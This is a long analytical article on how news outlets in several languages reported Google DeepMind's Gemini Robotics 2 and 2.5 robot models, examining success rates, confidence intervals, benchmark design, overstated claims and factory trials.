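The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small tests with high success rates. For 23 successes in 25 attempts, it gives an upper limit of about 103%. The Wilson formula avoids this by moving the middle of the interval towards 50%, and it moves it further when there are fewer attempts.

The first column of the table uses an assumed 25 attempts because Google's actual number is unknown. The rest of the table shows how the interval would narrow with more attempts.

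| Reported rate | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 75% to 98% | 85% to 96% | 89% to 94% |
| 40% | 23% to 59% | 31% to 50% | 35% to 45% |

Even 25 attempts per task would be enough to show that the robot is better at unscrewing bulbs (92%) than at screwing them in (36%). The confidence interval for 36% would run from about 20% to 55%, well below the interval for 92%. But 25 attempts wouldn't show that the robot is better at tying rubbish bags (44%) than at using a dustpan (32%), because the difference would be only three successes. News stories can safely report that the robot failed more often than it succeeded at most of the hand tasks, but they shouldn't rank those tasks.

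*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that researchers would need about 356 independent attempts with each of two models to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. It also warns that attempts can be correlated when they share a setup or an operator, or when the robot runs continuously. Correlation usually makes the true uncertainty larger than the Wilson formula suggests. If a Sharpa hand had been slightly out of adjustment on the day of the dustpan test, it would have impaired every attempt.

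### What a sound test requires

Google's omissions are typical of the field. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 recent vision-language-action (VLA) papers that followed standard practice. The papers most often used 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none reported confidence intervals.

*PhAIL* proposes a better test and tries it on four publicly available VLAs, none of them Google's. Each model controlled the same robot arm, moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. For comparison, a person also operated the arm remotely. The benchmark includes about 990 recorded runs, 396 of them by the human operator.

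Arkhangelskiy most strongly emphasizes switching between models at random within one session, without letting the tester know which one is in control. If a team tests the old model on Monday and the new one on Friday, a change in lighting could look like progress. A tester who knows the new model is running might also unintentionally place the scissors at a slightly easier angle.

The test also records how long each success takes, not just whether the robot finished before a deadline. An attempt that ends in an unrecoverable failure, such as dropping a battery outside the work area, counts as taking infinite time. Arkhangelskiy plots the share of attempts completed within a given time, so readers can find the success rate for any time limit. The curve's final height is the share of attempts that eventually succeed.

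Arkhangelskiy reduces this to one number by dividing the human operator's average time by the robot's, counting each unrecoverable failure as 240 seconds. Suppose the person always takes 20 seconds, while the robot takes 60 seconds in half of its attempts and fails in the other half. The robot's average is 150 seconds, so it works at about 13% of the human rate. Reporting only its 50% success rate would make it look much closer to useful.

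The best of the four models took about seven times as long per item as the human operator. The operator used the same arm and gripper, so slow hardware can't explain the difference. That fits a Reddit user's comment, quoted by Utomo, that robots move much faster when people pilot them.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, also recommends that researchers write down what counts as success before the test starts and have someone else do the scoring. It estimates that a margin of error of about ten percentage points requires around 100 attempts. For claims about unfamiliar objects, it says, the number of different objects matters more than the number of attempts. If Google made 25 attempts with one brand of rubbish bag, the 44% is evidence about that brand. Tying 25 different bags once each would give a householder a better idea of how the robot would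 handle their own bags.

A test of a humanoid would also need to count falls and every human intervention. Arkhangelskiy's measure leaves out the time spent on resets and interventions. That is reasonable for an arm on a bench, but it would overstate the performance of a humanoid that needed two people to lift it off the floor.

*CLIFT* comes closer to these standards in some respects. It reports 100 attempts at each of three tasks by a humanoid running an on-device Google model. After two rounds of practice and retraining, the robot succeeded almost every time at packing a box, inserting a bottle into a cup carrier and passing a plate between its hands. Two of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, so the test isn't fully independent. The team also scored the robot under the same fixed conditions it had practised in, so the near-perfect results are weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

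*CLIFT* shows how quickly practice can raise a success rate. One Hacker News user, quoted by Utomo, thought the 36% success rate for screwing in a bulb suggested that VLAs may not power tomorrow's robots. Another replied that language models had gone from 36% to 100% on many benchmarks within 18 months. The second user is more likely to be right about a specific task like this one, because a team can practise with a light bulb as often as it wants. Google DeepMind describes its November model as more dexterous and reliable, so the July rates are already dated.

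### Impressive, slow and frank

The Next Web called the July robots "impressive, and still slow". The praise is fair, because one model walked a humanoid across a room and also controlled a different robot that had grippers, and several of its success rates were above 70%.

观点新媒体 reports that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, admitted that the robots' movements still looked slow and deliberate. But The Next Web's introduction is wrong to say that DeepMind's figures show the robots to be "slow and clumsy". The success rates support "clumsy" for most of the hand tasks, but they don't include times. To measure how slow the robots were, a reporter would have had to time one in Google's footage and compare that with their own time for the same chore.

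The success rates support the site's judgement that such machines are far from ready for the home. A robot that tied a rubbish bag once a day, with a 44% chance of success and no second try, would fail about four days a week. The Next Web also reports Rao's explanation that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

The Next Web called Google "unusually frank" about the robot's limits. Google disclosed that it fails with a dustpan two times out of three, which suggests the company wasn't only trying to impress. Utomo looked for similar figures from four other robotics developers and found no success percentages from Figure, Tesla or Unitree. Physical Intelligence had published some results, but only relative to a baseline. Utomo sells customer-service software and could have missed a technical report, but the search still supports The Next Web's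 view.

Google was less frank outside the charts. Parada's post cites sealing a ziplock bag as an example of the model's "new level of physical dexterity", without mentioning in that passage that the robot failed 60% of the time. Google DeepMind's product page advertises "screwing in a light bulb" as a delicate action the model enables, but gives no success rate there.

The success rates still need an outside test, because Google chose the tasks, ran the attempts and decided which ones had succeeded. The low scores make it unlikely that the company invented flattering numbers, but it could have left out tasks on which the robot did worse. Humanoid Guide warns that the release contains no independent results, but The Next Web's article doesn't mention this. An outside laboratory with an Apollo 2 and access to the model could check the bag-tying rate in a few days, using bags that Google hadn't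 chosen.

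## Digital Trends and international outlets that reported the announcement

Some news sites covered the release mainly as product news, focusing on what the robots could now do. Digital Trends, an American consumer-technology site, published *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities* (Agarwal, 2026) about 13 hours after Google's announcement. According to the article's summary, humanoids can now walk, handle delicate tasks and coordinate with other robots, "all while staying safer around humans". The headline and summary don't mention success rates, slow movement or restricted access, nor do they mention the Computex collapse or any other robot failure.

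### "Better balance" and fewer falls

The Digital Trends headline lists three improvements. Teamwork is the closest to Google's text, since Parada announced collaboration between robots as a new feature. "Smarter hands" is fair shorthand for software that can control five-fingered hands, although the robot failed more than half its attempts on four of the five tasks Google tested with the Sharpa hands.

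"Better balance" goes beyond the launch post. Parada mentions balance only once, as something people need in tight, cluttered spaces, and reports no measurement of it. "Better" also implies a comparison, but Google's earlier models didn't control a humanoid's legs, so they provide no baseline. Apollo 2 may balance no better than it did under Apptronik's own software. Testing this would require running the same robot over the same course with each system and counting the stumbles.

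SiliconANGLE made the stronger claim that the new model can adjust a robot's centre of gravity "in a way that minimizes the risk of falls". Parada's post doesn't mention falls. A model that controls the legs could shift the robot's weight in time to prevent some of them. But a robot that walks, crouches and reaches to the floor has many more chances to fall than one that stands at a table and moves only its arms. Giving the model control of the legs could therefore increase the total number of falls even if it made each step safer.

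SiliconANGLE also changed a smaller detail. Parada wrote that the planning model, ER 2, helps robots with tasks that last several minutes and involve "hundreds of decisions", but SiliconANGLE reported hundreds of steps. Two hundred steps in five minutes would leave 1.5 seconds for each, which is hard to believe when Google admits its robots need to move faster. Two hundred decisions are much more plausible, because checking a camera image and deciding to carry on could count as one.

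The change makes the robots seem far more reliable than Google claimed. If a robot completed each step 99% of the time and couldn't retry, it would get through 200 steps in a row only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

SiliconANGLE explained the planner, ER 2, well. It described how ER 2 can find the last step the robot completed correctly and resume from there, and why a robot that recognises sooner that it has finished a job can start the next one sooner. It called ER 2 the main highlight of the release, while most outlets led with the walking humanoid. That was sensible for a site with business readers, since ER 2 was the only one of the three models that any developer could try.

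### Rewriting Google's post

The Robot Report, a robotics trade publication, ran *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). The article follows Parada's post almost paragraph by paragraph and attributes statements to the company about a dozen times. The staff writers toned down one sentence about what the model can enable by changing "can" to "could", and left out Parada's claim that the release is a milestone towards artificial general intelligence in the physical world.

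Many of the unattributed sentences, though, are Google's own, copied without quotation marks. Parada had written that the robots "have more to advance in movement speed" but that the release was an important step. The Robot Report attributed the remark about speed to DeepMind, then repeated the praise without attribution. Readers could easily mistake the company's assessment of its own product for the judgement of a specialist publication.

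The watering-can example changed too. Parada wrote that "we can ask" Apollo 2 to put the can away, meaning Google's researchers, while The Robot Report wrote that "users can ask it". Notimerica's *Gemini Robotics 2 permite el control inteligente de todo el cuerpo* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, similarly said that users will be able to give humanoids such instructions. At launch, only Google's selected partners could do so.

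Notimerica left out the remark about speed when it retold the example, but it described the limits on access more clearly than Google did. Parada wrote that the two models that move robots "are available to early-access partners", which sounds like an offer. Notimerica wrote that they are available *only* to those partners.

Colinmaire (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article for the French technology site Aruco, hedged some of Google's claims but not others. Colinmaire wrote that the model "pourrait désormais piloter" the five-fingered hand, roughly "can now reportedly control" it. French journalists often use this conditional form for claims they haven't confirmed, and a literal translation ("could now control") would lose much of the caution. But Colinmaire stated as fact that the robot can walk, bend and keep its balance. After describing the work with hands and grippers, Colinmaire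 warned that the results still vary widely.

The fullest account of Gemini Robotics 2's limits in a general news report came from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press). Its report, *谷歌发布新一代机器人AI模型 剑指“灵巧性”难题* (2026), appeared less than four hours after Google's announcement. It described the watering-can demonstration as pre-recorded and gave a 92% success rate for unscrewing a light bulb, with lower rates for tying rubbish bags and sealing ziplock bags. It also reported that the robots were still slow and that only partners and trusted testers could use the models that move them.

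财联社 also reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had bought several robotics start-ups in an earlier push into the field and then gradually scaled the work back. That history gives readers a reason not to assume that a promising demonstration will lead to a product.

### Six reports compared

The table applies the same questions to six articles, including three that earlier sections discussed in detail.

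| Outlet | Footage or pictures | Who it quotes or cites | Success rates | Speed and access | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Robot Report | Picture credited to Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | None | Both | None |
| Notimerica | Embedded videos; picture credited to Google | Google | None | Access only | None |
| 财联社 | Demonstration described as pre-recorded | Parada and Rao of Google DeepMind | 92% for a bulb; lower for bags | Both | Weaker results with bags |
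| The Next Web | A demo with Apollo 2 | Google DeepMind, Bloomberg and the Chosun Daily | 92%, 44% and 40% | Both | Frequent failures with bags |
| Engadget | Video made by Google | Google, and Parada through WIRED | None | No consumer sales planned soon | Tesla's teleoperated demo and missed target |
| TechRadar | Google's video and the Computex clip | Google's website and Qualcomm | None | Still in the research phase | The Computex collapse |

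The third column lists no independent roboticists. This is the most serious gap, because someone who works with humanoids could have told readers which parts of the demonstration were difficult and which were routine. A trade publication would have been well placed to ask one for comment.

The missing references to Computex matter much less. Google and Apptronik had nothing to do with the robot that fell there, so a reporter could leave the fall out of a product story without misleading anyone. Google's own success rates were far more relevant to the release.

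Six articles can't show how a whole country's press covered the launch. The table has one report in Spanish and one in Chinese, and other outlets in those languages may have covered it better or worse.

French-language headlines varied a good deal. Junet (2026) titled an article for the Quebec site Branchez-Vous *Gemini Robotics 2 contrôle un humanoïde de la tête aux pieds* ("Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid from head to toe"), though its summary calls the advance promising but experimental. Lellouche led with the failures in Numerama. One version of that headline described robots working without a human as making a lot of mistakes for now ("se trompent beaucoup… pour l’instant"), and the summary gives the 45.7% success rate for picking objects up from the floor. Both writers covered the same announcement, but someone who saw only Junet's headline would expect a much more capable robot.

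### From "safest" to "safe"

Parada wrote that ER 2 was Google's "safest robotics model to date" on benchmarks for following safety constraints and for human proximity. The claim applies to the planner, not the whole robot, and only in comparison with Google's earlier models.

The Robot Report kept all of this and attributed it to DeepMind. 财联社 kept the comparison with earlier models but left out the benchmarks. It reported that ER 2 was the company's safest robot model and did especially well at following instructions and keeping clear of people. The word "especially" implied a broader improvement, but Google had named only those two areas. Following instructions is also different from following safety constraints, because a planner that perfectly follows a dangerous instruction can still hurt someone.

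Digital Trends shortened the claim further in its summary, which said the humanoids themselves were "staying safer around humans". The word "safer" has some support, since ER 2 far outscored its predecessor on Google's human-proximity benchmark. But a planner's benchmark score can't show that a walking robot will hurt fewer people, particularly when the older models didn't control legs.

*Next-Generation Humanoid Robots Can Learn, Move and Work Together*, in the Indian trade magazine Electronics For You, omitted the safety comparison with the previous model. Its introduction says the technology helps humanoids "work safely alongside people". Parada presented work alongside people as a goal, and nothing in the launch material establishes that Apollo 2 can already do it safely.

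The same article changed what the robots can adapt to. Parada wrote that On-Device 2 can learn to run a new two-armed robot in a few hours, but Electronics For You wrote that the system can adapt to unfamiliar *environments* with minimal retraining. A model might learn to move new arms quickly and still fail in an unfamiliar kitchen, even with arms it has used for months. Parada claimed elsewhere that the planner helps robots cope with new situations, so the magazine may have merged the two passages.

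Horsey's (2026) Geeky Gadgets article, *Google Unveils Gemini Robotics 2 with Whole-Body Control*, departed furthest from the original. It credits its description of the system to AI Grid. Horsey wrote that the robots can keep their balance on uneven surfaces and suggested that teams of them could help with disaster response. Parada's post mentions neither, and uneven ground is a much harder test than a laboratory floor. According to the article's summary, the models also let humanoids "screw in light bulbs safely", but Google's success rate for that task was 36%.

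In July, Parada called Gemini Robotics 2 "our most advanced vision-language-action model". That description went out of date 103 days later, on 10 November, when Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5 as its "most capable" one. Such phrases rank a model only within one company's range, so a buyer can't use them to compare it with a competitor's.

### Reports that share a source

The articles on this launch often shared a source, so a claim that appears in several languages may not have been checked by several reporters. The Robot Report and Notimerica both worked from Google's post, so their agreement that the robot put away the watering can isn't independent confirmation.

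The opening of 财联社's report matches almost phrase for phrase that of OODA Loop's English-language news brief, *Google Unveils Gemini AI for Robots Struggling With Dexterity*. Both describe the launch as the latest effort to extend Gemini to robots that reason, plan multi-step tasks and adapt to human environments. They probably drew on the same earlier English report. Bloomberg's is a likely candidate, because The Next Web cited Bloomberg for the 92% success rate that 财联社 also reported.

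*Le nouveau modèle IA « Gemini Robotics 2 » de Google DeepMind est capable*, published by the French site Developpez.com, has an introduction that closely follows The Next Web's, with the same "physical AI" framing and the same qualification about DeepMind's own figures. In this case the copying helped readers because it kept the warning along with the praise.

### What product news can do well

A new model from a major laboratory is news, and a prompt, short report is useful even if the reporter can't test the model. Notimerica clearly explained to Spanish-speaking readers what each of the three models does. The Robot Report included details that matter to engineers, such as how few examples On-Device 2 needs to learn a new two-armed robot. Staying close to the source also prevents some errors, and The Robot Report's cautious copying misled readers less than Horsey's freer description did.

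A likely explanation for the missing limits is that Google put the success rates in charts and left them out of Parada's text, so a journalist who rewrote only the text would not have seen them. Lack of time doesn't explain the omission, since 财联社 reported several of the limits within four hours, while Horsey and Notimerica published four days after the launch and gave no success rates.

Describing the limits would not have taken much space either. "Google's robot tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts, and it still moves slowly" is 15 words long.

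## Wired, Scientific American and the distance to general-purpose robots

WIRED and Scientific American used the July release to ask how far a robot that can put away a watering can is from one that can do whatever its owner asks. Most product news skipped this question. WIRED covered the release on launch day, and Scientific American followed with a long feature in September. In November, Google published results for a newer model, which make it possible to check some of the July judgements.

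### What Google means by "physical AGI"

Carolina Parada, who runs robotics at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that Gemini Robotics 2 was another milestone on the way to "physical AGI", by which she meant getting "a robot to do anything that a human can". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across the full range of mental work.

Parada called the release "a real step" toward physical AGI, but The Next Web attributed that framing to WIRED. WIRED's Will Knight was much more restrained, writing that AI models can't yet perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training.

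The goal also predated the model. Robohorizon's *DeepMind's Vision* (2025) reports an interview in which Parada called "solving AGI in the physical world" the team's "north star", and Parada ended the July launch post with almost the same words. The team would probably have called any large improvement a milestone.

Taken literally, "anything that a human can" includes bathing a baby, rewiring a house and repairing a watch, and hardly anyone can do all three well. The definition also sets no standard for speed or reliability. A robot that ties a rubbish bag in fewer than half its attempts can in one sense do the task, but it is too unreliable to work as a cleaner.

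Parada's definition of physical AGI doesn't limit how much training each task may take, which is its biggest gap. Engineers could work towards it one chore at a time, collecting demonstrations for each. A stricter definition would require a robot to learn a new job as a new employee does, from a short explanation and a few tries. Going by Knight's qualification, the July robots are much closer to the chore-by-chore approach.

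A general-purpose robot can do many different tasks in unfamiliar places without preparation for each. This goal is more modest than physical AGI because such a robot wouldn't need to repair watches, but it would still need the ability that Knight says is missing.

Knight does give a reason to take Google's ambition seriously. He writes that Anthropic and OpenAI lead in chatbots and coding tools, but Google has the stronger record in robotics research.

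### Backflips and scrambled eggs

*Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, Rogers's Scientific American feature of 15 September 2026, gives the clearest account of the technical problem. It focuses on Kanishka Rao, a Google DeepMind engineer who grew up with the droids of *Star Wars* and Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, and remembers them as "helpful around the house but also sassy". Rao is working on the helpfulness because, as Rogers remarks, any chatbot can simulate the sass.

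Rao explains the difficulty by comparing a backflip with cooking eggs. A backflip requires a robot "to deeply understand yourself, your own body", he says, while cooking eggs requires it "to understand the world".

The physics of a backflip supports him. If a robot's centre of mass rises 50 cm, the robot is in the air for about 0.64 seconds and has to turn at an average of roughly 560 degrees per second. Once its feet leave the floor, it can't change the path of its centre of mass, though it can spin faster by tucking in its legs. Success depends mostly on the robot's weight, limb length and motor strength, which engineers can measure in advance. They can also rehearse the jump thousands of times in simulation.

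An egg is much harder to measure in advance. The fingers have to press hard enough to hold it without crushing it, and shells vary. Once the shell breaks, the contents flow and then set as they cook, so the right spatula movement keeps changing. A perfect model of the robot's own body wouldn't include any of this.

Walking is somewhere between the two. The robot needs a model of its own body to balance, but it also has to handle rugs, thresholds and toys on the floor. NASA's Valkyrie, for example, fell several times because its toes caught on cinder blocks.

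| Ability | What the robot has to get right | A useful measure | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobatics | Its own weight, strength and timing | Clean landings per attempt | Whether it can handle an egg |
| Walking | Balance on changing ground | Falls per hour on unfamiliar floors | Whether its hands are any use |
| Handling objects | The shape, weight, grip and softness of each object | Success rate and time with new objects | Whether it can stay on its feet |

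Developers can improve one of these abilities without improving the others. At Tesla's 2024 event, software moved the Optimus robots' legs while people controlled at least some of their hand movements. Rao's distinction would predict this split, and it also explains why the Beijing half-marathon was poor evidence of whether robots could do housework.

The distinction is imperfect. A hand with 22 degrees of freedom is also part of the robot's body, and controlling it is a large share of the work in cracking an egg. Acrobatics isn't a solved problem either, since Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed flip. But Rao is right about which kind of skill a household robot lacks most, and a robot that can't do a backflip could still be very useful in a kitchen.

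### From repeating motions to learning them

Rogers also explains how robots came to need training. A decade ago, he writes, they performed complicated but fixed sets of motions, which made them useful in places such as car assembly lines. Parada told him that such robots sometimes need a workspace arranged to the centimetre or millimetre, because "all they're doing is repeating motions". If someone leaves a box in the wrong place, the robot carries on as if the box weren't there.

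Machine learning replaced much of that detailed instruction with examples and practice. Rogers illustrates the change with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned from thousands of human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A year after beating the European champion, it defeated Lee Sedol, one of the game's greatest players.

Robots can practise by trial and error too, but much more slowly. A computer can simulate a game of Go perfectly and play it very fast, whereas cooking a real egg takes minutes and uses up the egg. Even a robot that made one attempt a minute for eight hours a day would need almost six years to make a million attempts.

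This is why Google wants a model to use what it learns in one job, or in one kind of robot body, in the next. Rogers calls the light bulb in the July demonstration "almost beside the point" because this transfer is the real aim. If it works, a million attempts spread across many robots and chores could help with all of them.

The July success rates measure how often a robot tied a bag, but not how much of the skill came from practice with other objects or other robots. Google could find out by training one copy of the model with bag-tying examples from a two-armed robot and another copy without them, then testing both on Apollo 2. The difference between the two success rates would measure how much those examples helped.

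### What changed with Gemini Robotics 2.5

On 10 November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, its new vision-language-action (VLA) model. The most detailed report of the results is *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Google tested the model on more than 200 tasks, which according to 凤凰网 included tying ribbons on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette.

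Google compared the new model with an earlier baseline. 智东西 gives both success rates for seven tasks.

| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
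| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

智东西 says the model works on Apollo 2 with Sharpa hands and on the Franka Duo with grippers, but doesn't say which robot did each task. That matters because the gripper had done much better than the hands on most of the July tasks, though the tasks were different.

The seven tasks are probably among the most flattering. Google reported relative gains in success rate of 30% to 100% across the types of task, which would lift a 40% success rate to between 52% and 80%. The success rate for taking down the cup rose by about 159%, and the rate for the pastry task became twenty times as high. Most of the other 200 tasks must have improved much less than these two.

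凤凰网 left out the word "relative", so readers could mistake the gain for one of 30 to 100 percentage points. A gain of 100 points would require a robot's success rate to rise from 0% to 100%.

The July percentages also can't be compared with the November ones to measure progress. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% with a dustpan in July, but the earlier baseline scored 0% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan in November, so either the baseline was a different model or the test had changed. The jump from 0% to 52% is a fair comparison only because Google presents it as one test of two models.

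Google reported that the new model worked 20% to 30% faster, a modest gain that would cut a one-minute chore to about 46 to 50 seconds. The robots were slow in July and probably remained slow. If a robot took seven times as long as a person before the upgrade, it would still take more than five times as long after it.

Dexterity, or skill in handling objects, improved more, but Google's claims about it grew faster than the skill itself. In July, Parada treated human-level dexterity as something still to achieve, and The Next Web reported that Rao considered true dexterity a distant goal. Google DeepMind now says on its product page that Gemini Robotics 2.5 "unlocks human-level dexterity". The model fails to fold trousers in 60% of its attempts, so it hasn't reached that level. Going from 0% to 40% is still a big step, because trousers change shape whenever the robot touches them.

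The strongest new evidence concerns **reliability**. Apollo 2 sorted brackets for Mercedes-Benz with a 96% success rate. Jeff Cardenas, the chief executive of Apptronik, said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of post-training (extra training for a particular job) and that its performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. Cardenas sells the robot, and 智东西 doesn't report the size of the drop. But robots often do worse outside the setting they trained in, so a small drop would be an important result.

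One commenter quoted by 智东西 pointed out that the remaining 4% matters most on an assembly line. If the 96% success rate applies to single brackets, a robot sorting one a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to notice each mistake before the wrong bracket reached a car. The robot would fill a tray of ten without a mistake only about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%). If the 96% applies to whole trays, the robot is much more accurate.

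The factory result dominated the November headlines. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) at least makes clear in its title that these were tests. *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids* (Daws, 2026) makes the model sound like a finished industrial product, although Google was offering it only to its robotics partners. Readers had to look for the success rates in July, but by November the best one was prominent and the 40% for trousers was much easier to overlook.

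Google's new system also adjusts the robot's movements as it works to avoid physical hazards. According to 智东西, this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. If these are also relative gains, the 43% could mean a rise from 30% to 43% or from 60% to 86%, so the figure alone doesn't show how safe the robot is near people.

None of these results measures walking or balance. The November figures are good evidence of progress in handling objects, such as the eggs Rao mentions, but they provide almost no evidence about falls.

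### A trial, a job and general-purpose work

"Deployment" can describe very different arrangements. In a pilot, a company tests whether a robot can do a job and can remove it without disrupting production. In a repeated factory job, the plant depends on the robot's output every shift and needs a substitute if it breaks down. With a general-purpose robot, a manager could move it to a different job in an unfamiliar building without weeks of preparation by engineers.

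Mercedes-Benz has the longest documented history with Apptronik's robots. Reuters' *Mercedes-Benz takes stake in robotics maker Apptronik, tests robots in factories* reported in March 2025 that the carmaker was testing them for moving components to the production line and checking quality. Trials in Kecskemét and Berlin had been running for around a year by then, according to heise online's *Humanoid robots*.

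People did much of the early work by teleoperating the robots. CarSifu's *Mercedes-Benz takes stake in robotics maker Apptronik, tests robots in factories*, a copy of the Reuters report, says there were only "a handful" of robots and that they learned specific tasks this way. In the trade magazine Assembly, the Mercedes executive Jörg Burzer said that production employees had passed on their knowledge through teleoperation, and that the company was now moving to autonomous operation in Berlin.

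The November 2026 trial shows progress on that point, because Google says Apollo 2 sorted the brackets autonomously. Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele*, a Slovenian report, confirms the task and the two plants, Kecskemét and Sindelfingen. But Google still calls the work a proof of concept, more than two and a half years after the first trials began. The delay doesn't rule out progress, since Apptronik replaced the robot and Google replaced the software in that time, but it does suggest that carmakers want much more evidence than a video before they rely on a humanoid.

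| Site or customer | Robots | Task | Human help | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz, March 2025 | "A handful" of Apollos | Moving components, checking quality | Staff taught them by teleoperation | Pilot |
| Mercedes-Benz, November 2026 | Apollo 2, number undisclosed | Sorting metal brackets | Autonomous, according to Google; no count of interventions | Proof of concept |
| GXO Logistics, from November 2026 | Up to 1,000 Apollos over four years | Warehouse work | To be established in trials | Plan |

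The GXO agreement is the largest of the three and the least certain. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the rollout depends on successful trials. The 1,000 robots are a maximum, which would average 250 a year, and GXO could take very few if the trials go badly.

The plan uses Robotics-as-a-Service, in which customers pay to use robots instead of buying them. This could eventually produce better evidence than a pilot, because a warehouse that keeps paying after the trial has presumably found that the robots do enough work to justify the fees and the wages of anyone who has to intervene when they fail.

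Rogers also cites BMW's deployment of humanoids in one of its factories as an example of the enthusiasm for the industry. He doesn't say how many robots there are, how many hours they work or how much human help they get, so his example shows only that another carmaker has used humanoids in a plant.

A humanoid that sorted brackets perfectly for a year would still be doing only one job, in a setting that suits robots unusually well. Factory parts are identical, the bins stay in the same place and the staff know to keep clear. To call the robot general-purpose, its makers would have to show that it could also unload a dishwasher in an unfamiliar home, without weeks of training on dishwashers.

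### Which robots the software can run on in the United States

Google's plan depends on other companies' hardware. Parada told The Next Web that the goal is an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". However, new US rules will limit which robots customers can buy.

Press accounts differ on which robots those rules cover. The Next Web, citing Axios, reported at the time of the July release that the US had moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. Rogers writes that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment, barred new foreign-built humanoids and robot dogs. By that description, the rule would also cover new German humanoids, such as a future version of the NEURA robot that collapsed at Computex.

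Google's main demonstration robot, Apollo 2, comes from Apptronik, a Texas company, so the restriction shouldn't stop it if Apptronik also builds it in the US. The same goes for Boston Dynamics, another American partner of Google's. Agile Robots, a third partner, is German, so whether the restriction applies to it depends on which account of the rules is right and where it builds its robots.

The restriction on Chinese robots mainly limits access to cheaper and more varied hardware. *CLIFT* had already adapted Google's on-device model to the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, so the software can run on Chinese machines. Existing machines may also remain available, since the bar applies to *new* robots. Rogers reports that Unitree took several of its newest models through US certification about a month before the bar.

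Having fewer robots to choose from could slow research a little, because a model meant to run any robot has to train on different ones. Google can still work with foreign robots abroad under the rules, and its most important factory trial took place in Hungary and Germany.

### More data, or a better way to learn?

Roboticists who are optimistic about general-purpose robots tend to think robots mainly lack practice. *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot 'Robot Park'* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes one attempt to provide it, a site in Austin that Apptronik opened to collect real-world data for training humanoids with Google DeepMind.

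Google is also using simulation to give robots more practice. 智东西 reports that Gemini 4 Argon can build a simulated copy of a real scene from images and generate thousands of variations for a robot to train in. Argon can also analyze a video of a failed attempt, suggest what went wrong, and test a fix in simulation and on real robots. Engineers used to do that work by hand, so each improvement in general-purpose AI could now speed up robotics too.

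Rao is less optimistic, because robots still learn much less efficiently than people. The Mercedes trial supports both him and the optimists, since a few weeks of extra training is quick for industrial robotics, but a new employee would probably learn to sort the brackets on the first morning.

How much this matters depends on how much preparation each new task takes. If every household chore took three weeks, a single team would need almost 58 years to teach a robot 1,000 of them. But many teams could work at once, and a company can teach a skill once and copy it to every robot it has sold. People can't copy skills this way, so slow learning is less of a handicap for a robot than for a person. It becomes a serious handicap when a home contains something nobody prepared for, such as an oddly shaped bin or a cupboard door that sticks.

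Touch may be another bottleneck. A camera can't directly measure how hard a finger is pressing on an eggshell, and Google doesn't list a separate touch signal among the inputs to its on-device model. The robot can infer some of the force from its joint readings, and 智东西's figure of 100% for picking up pastries with tongs suggests that a robot can do some delicate work with the inputs it has. It is unclear whether those inputs are enough for buttons, zips and wet dishes. More video of people doing these chores wouldn't necessarily settle the question, because video doesn't record pressure.

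Sergey Levine raises a different doubt by demanding large-scale tests in real environments. He isn't sceptical of the whole approach, since his company, Physical Intelligence, also builds AI models for robots. Google's 200 tasks address his concern better than the July videos did, but 凤凰网 describes them as laboratory tests, which don't show whether a robot can do the same task in many different kitchens.

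Google could help settle the disagreement about learning by publishing how many examples and days of training each of those 200 tasks took. If later models need much less preparation for tasks of similar difficulty, robots are getting closer to the stricter version of physical AGI. If success rates keep rising but every new chore still takes weeks, Google will have a growing collection of well-trained skills, which could be a very good business but would not be what Parada described.
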